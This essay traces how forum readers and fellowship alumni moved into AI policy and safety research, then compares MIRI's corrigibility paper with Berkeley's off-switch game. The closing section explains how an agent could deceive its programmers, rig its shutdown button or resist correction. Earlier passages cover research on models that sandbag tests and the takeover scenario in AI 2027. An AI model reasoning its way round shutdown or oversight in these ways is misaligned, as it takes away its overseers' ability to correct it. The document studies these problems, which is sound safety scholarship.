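| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Researches AI policy and trains newcomers; began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Advises Washington on technology; Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch and $42 million in 2021 |
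| 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Pays for fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |
| 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and researches their risks for the British government |
| 2023 | US AI Safety Institute, since renamed twice | Tests advanced models for the US Department of Commerce |

GovAI and CSET gave people a way to work on AI policy without joining a government. Horizon then made it cheap for government offices to take them on, since American law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Demand for such people rose sharply after ChatGPT was released. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in Washington within months. Most had links to effective altruism, and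 some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

The funding and connections came mainly from effective altruism, so a job at one of these institutions doesn't show that someone was recruited through a forum. A lawyer could join CSET without ever having read LessWrong, and a congressional fellow who had read it would have little reason to mention it in an official biography.

### Two alignment researchers in government

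Of the two, Christiano, an early LessWrong user, is more clearly a forum recruit. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce named him head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He had already started a project that tested companies' frontier models from the outside and became the non-profit METR. His duties at the institute included advising on how to run such tests and reduce the risks they revealed, according to his official biography from NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses the institute.

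That July the institute published its first draft guidance for developers on judging and limiting the risk that people will misuse their models. Christiano's team produced the guidance, which closely matches his job description, but the public record does not show which parts were his. The guidance was voluntary, so its publication is not evidence that any company became safer.

Irving left DeepMind in 2024 to become a research director at the British institute, and later became its chief scientist. He has written on LessWrong but may not have been recruited through it. At the institute he kept working on debate, his earlier proposal to have two AI systems argue before a human judge.

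In 2025 Irving and three colleagues at the institute published a sketch of how a company might use debate to argue that an AI system was safe enough to do research inside the company. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and regulators of nuclear power already ask for them. The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
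3. It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The work it does can tolerate a few errors.

The sketch depends mostly on the second claim, which nobody has established. For example, a system might learn to win debates by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The sketch is useful mainly because it breaks a vague assurance into claims that researchers can test one at a time.

The British institute has also hired from the newer training programmes. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* lists Joseph Bloom, a former fellow whom Neel Nanda mentored, as the institute's head of model transparency. His team studied whether testers can catch a model that deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. One group of researchers trained some models to underperform, and another group could not reliably identify them, which matters to a government that relies on tests.

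### Larsen, Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Thomas Larsen entered policy through MATS, a research fellowship where he worked in 2022 and 2023 with John Wentworth, a regular LessWrong writer, and Nate Soares of MIRI. He continued that work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress. He says that without MATS he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, because he liked mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of decision-making under uncertainty that its inventors published largely on the Alignment Forum.

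In April 2024 the center published a model bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to get a licence from a new federal agency. Congress did not pass it. Larsen had moved quickly from abstract theory to lobbying, without needing much of the experience that MATS Research's interviewees wanted. He then joined the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI.

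Kokotajlo's career depended more directly on the forums. He began writing frequently on LessWrong as a philosophy graduate student. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year prediction that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him in 2022 to work on governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, and returned to forecasting in public.

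In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Larsen, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, early in 2027, a fictional American company builds AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The company uses many copies of this AI to speed up its research and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one ending the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The five chose 2027 as the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

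Part of the forecast extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete. One version assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, so if the first took six months, the second would take 5.4 and the third 4.86. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 60 months in total, so the curve reaches infinitely long tasks on a fixed date, whatever the starting length. Critics objected that the available data gave little support for this shape. The forecast also used ordinary exponential growth and other methods, so the objection weakens it but does not refute it.

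*AI 2027* reached people who don't read LessWrong. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. This is unusually clear evidence that a forum recruit's work reached the top of a government, but the report may not have affected any of his decisions.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI work, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

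Critics worried that the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, cited bias, misinformation and threats to copyright and privacy as examples. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pass one AI law and then lose interest. In that case, time spent on catastrophic risks would come at the expense of these other problems.

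The critics also saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Raji argued that licences would protect such companies from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

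Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He described the OpenAI grant as support for safety work, not an investment, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

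The evidence on whether the fellowship programme selected people for their views is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy would probably attract people who shared the funder's concerns.

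Politico did not show that a Horizon fellow had changed a bill. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. The article's best evidence of lobbying is about RAND, a think tank that received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND said its funders had no influence on its conclusions.

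The AI companies also disagreed about whether licences would help them. Sam Altman had urged Congress to introduce them, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Horizon named its fellows and their employers on its website, so Fortune's (2023) summary of the affair as an organisation "covertly wielding influence" is too strong. But the connection to Open Philanthropy was easy to miss, and it was reasonable for critics to demand fuller disclosure.

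Zwetsloot said he would prefer governments to have enough permanent experts that they did not need the fellowships, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Many fellows became permanent staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can call that a success, but it would worry anyone who thinks the programme favours one view of AI.

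Some people within AI safety had similar doubts. In his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, Richard Ngo worried that the movement was too inclined to seek power. His examples included gaining influence in governments and companies, keeping information secret, favouring people who shared its concerns when awarding jobs and grants, and recruiting secondary-school students.

### Campaigning in public

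Public campaigns for a pause began in earnest in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, most of whose founders were CFAR alumni, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. A week later Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that six months was far too little. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring to organise protests and lobby politicians. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had been active in effective altruism for years, leads its American counterpart. MIRI has since joined the campaign for a halt.

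Nobody seems to have published a count of campaigners who came from the forums. PauseAI's early protests drew between a handful and a few dozen people, and the size of its online groups is a poor measure of how many people regularly work for it. A campaign needs supporters who have never heard of LessWrong, so the share who came from the forums should fall if the campaign succeeds.

Campaigners have had a mixed reception from other people worried about AI. Of the 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety*, three opposed advocating a pause and one supported it, though the subject did not come up in every interview. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make progress more sudden once it ended, and drive some development to places with looser rules. Her first objection is strongest if today's methods will carry over to much more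 capable systems. The risk of sudden progress depends on whether companies could keep accumulating chips during the pause, and the risk of development moving elsewhere depends on whether governments could enforce the pause internationally.

People also disagreed about style. Four interviewees thought some voices in AI safety were too extreme or strange, citing, for example, Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster and PauseAI's protests. David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, thought people were too timid, because a blunt warning that AI might take over gets attention. Daniel Filan contrasted AI safety, which has mostly tried to influence AI companies from within, with environmentalism, which mostly protests against oil companies from outside. He found it hard to say which approach works better.

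Work in government and policy institutes can conflict with public campaigning. Elmore has argued that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because it could reduce their influence. If she is right, the number of forum recruits who work on campaigns depends partly on which jobs funders will pay for, not only on what recruits think would help.

### The American institute in late 2026

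The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Collin Burns lost the director's job in April 2026 after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later.

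The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Burns's removal shows that, when the political mood changes, this experience can disqualify researchers who hope to move into government. Christiano cannot take part in the center's model evaluations, the main reason he was hired, because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Limited funding and pay make recruitment even harder. The center received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, as it had in each of the previous two. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a House bill that would establish the center in law and double its budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it was hard to attract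 people who could easily earn more in the private sector.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior agency officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. By November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might soften or withhold unwelcome findings, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring more attention and money. Congress had been asking since August why the center no longer published its reports on AI systems. Without those reports, outsiders cannot judge what its remaining researchers achieve.

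According to AP's figures, the British institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, so a forum recruit who wants to test models for a government now has better prospects in London than in Washington.

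## Research fellowships since 2021 and where their alumni work

MIRI's workshops for programmers ended in early 2020. From the winter of 2021–22, people who wanted to move into alignment research could instead apply for a fellowship and spend two or three months on a project with an experienced researcher. MATS, the largest of these programmes, says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Its best-documented survey is less conclusive, because over half of the alumni did not answer. Far fewer alumni seem to have gone into work on AI capabilities, with estimates ranging from one person for every 35 in safety jobs to one for every eight.

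### From application to job

MATS began as a project by full-time Stanford students. Unlike MIRI's workshops, it brings in researchers from many organisations to mentor a few fellows each. Mentors have come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others.

For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, in London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Each fellow has a research manager, who helps with planning and tells the mentor about problems. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, so some spend more than a year in the programme before they look for a job.

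Admission has become much harder. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022. Four years later it made offers to around 120 of about 2,200 applicants (5.5%), according to MATS's analysis of its selection process (2026). A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed. The best 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

For experimental research, MATS calculated the score like this:

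score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution made up 35% of the total score and was weighted 50% for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics, so mathematics counted for 7% of the total. MIRI had built its first workshops around mathematicians, so a typical recruit from 2013 might not have scored well. Theorists could still apply through a separate track. Mentors also had their own priorities, and those working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gave mathematics more weight.

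In practice, applicants also need some research experience, though it is not an official requirement. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, describes the people employers have most wanted as "iterators", who develop existing lines of research through experiments. Demand has begun to change as organisations grow and AI tools take over more of the programming.

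For some fellows, MATS is a long job trial. Adam Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, at a retreat for Harvard's AI safety student group. He then did MATS at Redwood, took time off from university and has worked there since. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to join MATS in early 2023. He decided that AI systems that deceive their developers were the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for them, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. He found some of its first staff at MATS and says the company would not exist without the programme.

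### How many fellows come from the forums

No fellowship seems to have published the share of its participants who came through LessWrong or a similar site. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, understood that many people at MATS came out of the discussions around Yudkowsky, but he said he did not know the programme's full history. He is a donor to MATS, which sponsors his podcast.

Some alumni were forum readers, including Kidd and another graduate who, in a 2024 survey, called MATS the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences". But as AI safety student groups multiplied, MATS aimed more of its advertising at them. The forums have also become a less common way into effective altruism, which used to supply many of the field's recruits. In the EA Survey, the share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to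 under 10% by 2024.

Personal connections still help applicants. In 2026, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. A LessWrong regular might know such a person, but so might a member of a student group or a former intern. The forums therefore probably account for a smaller share of fellows than of MIRI's workshop participants, though nobody has figures showing how much smaller.

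LessWrong remains important to fellows as a place to publish. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Fellows who found MATS elsewhere, such as through a university, may also end up writing for the site.

### The 2024 survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, so there were about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied:

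- 49% (35 people) were working or interning in alignment or control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if its goals are bad.
- 29% (21 people) were doing alignment research independently.
- 1.4% (one person) was working or interning on AI capabilities.

MATS first published the capabilities figure as 7%, or five people. Two of the five had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered, and two others had replied too late for the statistics. Including the two late replies would make the figure three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thinks this would be misleading, because several other alumni also replied late and were left out.

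The first two groups together make up 78% of respondents but only 36% of all alumni, because 85 people didn't reply. The true share doing alignment research would be 36% if none of those 85 were doing it and 90% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely. If the missing alumni were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment research, the share would be about 57%.

The true share is probably below 78%, because alumni who have left the field are likely to be under-represented, as in the reader surveys. Based on the survey, the true share doing capabilities work could in principle be anything from under 1% to 55%.

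It is also unclear whether independent research should count as a career destination. Some independent researchers have grants and a settled programme, while others are between jobs. One respondent called the life "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had been applying for safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt whether they would do much good. Presumably, some of the 29% have since found jobs in the field and others have left it.

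The remaining fifth of respondents included a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. Of all respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

### Later estimates

The later figures come with less explanation of how anyone arrived at them.

| Estimate | People covered | In AI safety | In capabilities or other laboratory work |
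|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 early alumni | 49% employed, 29% independent | 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS recruitment post for summer 2026 | Alumni of a programme with 446 fellows so far | About 80% | Not given |
| Comment on MATS's career data, 2026 | Not given | Eight roles for each one in capabilities | One role for every eight in safety |
| Christopher Clay's estimate | 647 people from nine fellowships | Similar to MATS | 4.5% at frontier laboratories, outside safety teams |

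The 80% in the recruitment post is close to the 78% from 2024, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The post refers to people who "work directly in AI safety/security" and does not mention independent researchers. It also covers later and much larger groups of fellows. It gives no response rate or method, and it was written to attract applicants.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its results for each group of fellows add up to about 101 out of 106 people at AI safety organisations, or 95%, but its summary puts the share at 50–80% or more. The two figures presumably use different definitions. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to answer, and treats the survey as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

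The eight-to-one ratio comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The commenter presumably works at MATS, since they refer to "our alumni", and cites the programme's long-term career data. The 2024 survey gives a ratio of 35 to one counting only people with jobs, or 56 to one including independent researchers.

Non-response alone could explain the gap. If the 85 alumni who did not respond were as likely as the respondents to work in safety, 42 of them would do so, raising the total from 35 to 77. If just nine of the 85 worked on capabilities, they and the one respondent who did would make ten, a ratio of about eight to one. The survey could easily have missed nine such people, especially if they expected a safety programme to disapprove of their jobs.

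Career data gathered from public profiles would include these people. MATS said in 2024 that it was researching where every graduate had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and most of the information was public. The newer ratio may come from that work. It may also reflect a real change in where fellows go, since the AI industry has grown greatly and later fellows are more often engineers any laboratory would want to hire.

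How jobs are classified also matters. In the 2024 survey, people on the safety teams of frontier laboratories generally chose alignment or control, but some also ticked capabilities. An outsider might classify the same job titles as either safety or capabilities work.

Clay built his dataset from the profiles of people at nine fellowships. His 4.5%, about 30 people, counts those with jobs at frontier laboratories unless they were explicitly on a safety team. It could include a policy adviser at OpenAI, but would miss an engineer training models at a smaller company. Several of the nine programmes also train people for policy or journalism, who would seldom become engineers at a laboratory. His choice of fellowships and jobs could therefore both make his figure lower than one for MATS alone. Clay treats the results as a rough guide because he worked quickly, used AI tools to extract some of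 the data, and judged by eye who was in AI safety.

### Why fellows want laboratory jobs

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which employers they wanted at a careers fair, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter who worked in AI policy found this striking and suspected that most of the fellows would do more good at a government institute, at METR or in a new organisation.

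Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and was mentoring ten of the fellows, thought their preferences were reasonable. In that programme 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, and some of the best teams in the subject were at the laboratories. He also thought beginners would learn more engineering there, and was sceptical of inexperienced researchers founding organisations. The commenter replied that MATS chooses the mentors and so strongly influences its fellows' interests. With more mentors in AI governance, more fellows would presumably have wanted policy jobs.

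MATS at first had limited success recruiting policy researchers as mentors. Its staff suggested that its connections to the rationalist community in Berkeley might put some of them off. Other fellowships, including those at GovAI and Horizon, were already competing for these researchers.

Fellows also differed in how much they cared about AI risk. MATS asked mentors to rate this out of ten, where five meant the fellow might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. The median was eight. Among fellows rated five or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier laboratory, compared with 27% of the others. Laboratory mentors may have been stricter judges, or they may have attracted people who were more interested in the career than in the risk. A critic pointed out that mentors who had chosen laboratory jobs were not ideal judges of whether fellows wanted such jobs for the right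 reasons.

### People who take more than one fellowship

Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

| Fellowship | Main subject | People | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Alignment | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | AI governance | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | AI safety and governance | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | AI safety and governance | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
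| Talos | European AI policy | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | AI safety | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | AI safety, drawing on other sciences | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | Journalism about AI | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | AI policy | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| **All** | | **647** | **12.4%** | **11.1%** |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people attended two of the nine programmes.

Clay had expected these fellowships to lead directly to jobs, so he was surprised that over a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. The final share will be higher, because his data include people who were still in their first. At ERA, a fifth had already moved on to another programme. By contrast, more people came to MATS from other fellowships than left it for them, which fits its reputation as one of the hardest to enter.

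A second fellowship can be a sensible step if changing career takes six months of mentoring and financial support, since two three-month programmes provide that. It can also mean that someone looked for a job and didn't find one. The data don't show which is the case, and a placement rate that includes further fellowships as work in AI safety would count both as successes.

Only a small share of participants had done another fellowship before these supposedly advanced programmes, so the field was still taking in newcomers.

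### Whether they needed the fellowship

Some fellows had been heading for AI safety anyway. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, eight fellows said that if MATS had not existed, they would most likely have done mentored alignment research somewhere else. Others named technical jobs unrelated to safety, university courses or research on their own.

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. This suggests they valued the programme highly, but people willing to work unpaid for two months are also quite likely to find another way into the field. Among respondents who reported publications, 78% thought the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have been published without MATS. The figure would be more useful if it separated the two answers.

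The alumni who answered in 2025 most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by strengthening their CV (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV or a reference may only affect which of two equally good applicants gets a job. Either can also save the employer time.

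One respondent to the 2024 survey said MATS had made them feel they did not belong in AI safety and had slowed their involvement. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

AI Safety Camp, which has brought beginners together on research projects since 2018, paid for an outside assessment and published it. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who appear to have moved suddenly into research may not have needed the camp to do so. The same objection applies equally to LASR Labs, another research programme, and to Talos. LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni have worked in AI safety or security, and Talos reports the same of 58 out of 83 alumni.

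An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it narrowly rejected. MATS is in a good position to publish one because its admissions involve a lot of luck. Depending on the year, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Results on a standard programming test helped predict who was admitted, but not how mentors later rated them. Applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff are therefore probably similar.

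In 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list. Suppose that none of them later got a place and, to use invented figures, that 60% of them work in AI safety in 18 months, compared with 80% of the 60 fellows who only just got in. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 16 points, so a 20-point gap would be good evidence that the programme had an effect. A 10-point gap would not be, and MATS would have to combine several years of data or pool its data with other fellowships.

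Some people who run these programmes doubt that this would measure the right thing, because they expect a few exceptional fellows to do most of the good, and a comparison of borderline applicants would leave those fellows out. One counterargument is that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Kidd says that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into the field sooner, not to find people who would otherwise never have entered it. If so, the comparison should measure how long each group took to find a job.

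Kidd also objects to choosing fellows by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want the best applicants, and he thinks advanced AI may arrive too soon to devote a programme to an experiment. Looking up what past applicants are doing now would avoid both problems, since MATS already has their scores and most of their jobs are public.

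## How forum-trained and academically trained researchers differ

In the mid-2010s, teams at MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to work out how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. MIRI's team set five requirements and showed that its best idea did not meet them all. The Berkeley team proved that a robot in a simplified game would leave its off switch alone if it was unsure what people wanted and those people made sensible choices. Both teams relied on mathematics and neither tested an AI system, so they differed mainly in how they treated assumptions that might be false. Several leading researchers have had both forum and university training, so the division between the two is less clear than it sounds.

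### MIRI's shutdown problem

An AI that pursues a fixed goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) looked for a way to remove that reason, and defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it.

In their model, an agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. One describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while the other rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

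1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

The obvious solution, using the normal function until someone presses the button and the shutdown function afterwards, gives the agent a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. If shutting down scores too little, the agent gains by deceiving its programmers so that they leave the button alone. If it scores too much, the agent gains by provoking a shutdown, perhaps by doing something alarming.

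Utility indifference, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, balances the two cases. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the shutdown score plus a correction:

correction = E[normal score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if somebody presses]

E is the average the agent expects, given its first action. Suppose it expects 100 from its normal work and 20 from shutting down. The correction is 80, so it expects 100 either way and will not give up anything to make a shutdown less likely.

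Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this solution. One is that the agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds stop when someone presses the button. For example, if an agent is writing software for construction machinery that cannot stop, the shutdown score might fall from 20 to −1,000. The correction then rises from 80 to 1,100, so the agent still expects 100. It would therefore not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery safe.

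The other fault is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose its normal work scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score when the button is unpressed would be 10. The correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so building the arm has twice the expected score of watching. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage after any bad result, so that people would press the button.

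Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second fault. They were less hopeful about fixing the first, because compensating the agent is central to the technique.

They also rejected two other approaches. Penalties for deception would encourage the agent to look for kinds of deception that the penalties did not cover. They thought a system that searches for ways to harm its makers is badly designed, even if its makers expect the search to fail. Making the agent unsure of its goal would not be enough. If its programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging everyone.

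### Berkeley's off-switch game

The Berkeley team thought uncertainty was more promising. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human. The robot wants what is best for her but does not know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off. Switching it off is worth zero.

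A rational human who knows *U* will let the robot proceed only if *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average, while the better of the robot's other two options is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worth less, because the human prevents bad outcomes that the robot cannot identify in advance.

For example, suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

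| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot gains 4 by waiting instead of acting, and this gain comes from the human's knowledge. If lightning cut the robot's power at random 40% of the time, the robot would learn nothing about its plan from the interruptions and would do better to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the main difference from MIRI's model, in which the best result was an agent indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button.

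The result weakens if people make mistakes. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This falls below 2 once she is wrong more than 40% of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own best guess. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would wait only for someone who was wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

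Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then propose poor actions. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### MIRI's objections and Russell's reply

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper funded by MIRI, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose programmers have made a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the Berkeley team's wider framework for machines that learn a person's preferences from their behavior.

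In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The robot's program has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which would make it value the risky action at 2 or 54. A faulty robot always takes the risk, whatever the human tells it. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the human's average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average however well she plays.

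Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers build in automatic obedience, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from a working robot and nothing from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a robot that can avoid situations where she could shut it down will do so, and the losses return. Carey concludes that the Berkeley theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

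*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug for an AI to ignore a mistaken human. It looks like a feature in the toddler example but a bug in the sign error example. Carey's argument about the purpose of an off switch is stronger, because people need one most when the rest of the design has failed.

Yudkowsky raised a more general objection, which MIRI calls the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI might refuse to shut down, study people until it had nothing more to learn, and then act on its conclusions. In the example above, a robot that could discover whether the action was worth +10 or −10 would average 6 without any off switch. If the human sometimes made mistakes, the robot would do better without her. This is harmless if the robot's conclusions are correct, but if its way of working out what people want is flawed, it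 will reach the wrong answer and have no further reason to listen to them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. In MIRI's example, an AI was sure people wanted the universe filled with office supplies and was unsure only about the details. Russell replied that this could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He also argued that an AI whose idea of human values was 0.1% wrong would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

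Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop asking while still uncertain if it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. He thought any learning rule anyone could currently write down would settle on values very far from human ones.

Scott Alexander, who arranged the exchange, would not say who was right. He thought the disagreement depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

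The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than this suggests. The Berkeley paper had already warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The two sides still disagree about how wrong a learned model of human values is likely to be, which neither paper's theorems address.

### Differences in method

| | *Corrigibility* | *The Off-Switch Game* |
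|---|---|---|
| Authors' institutions | MIRI and Oxford | Berkeley, with one author also at OpenAI |
| Main result | Utility indifference does not meet all five requirements | An uncertain robot gains by deferring to a rational human |
| Theorems | Six | Two, and a corollary |
| Tests on an AI system | None | None |
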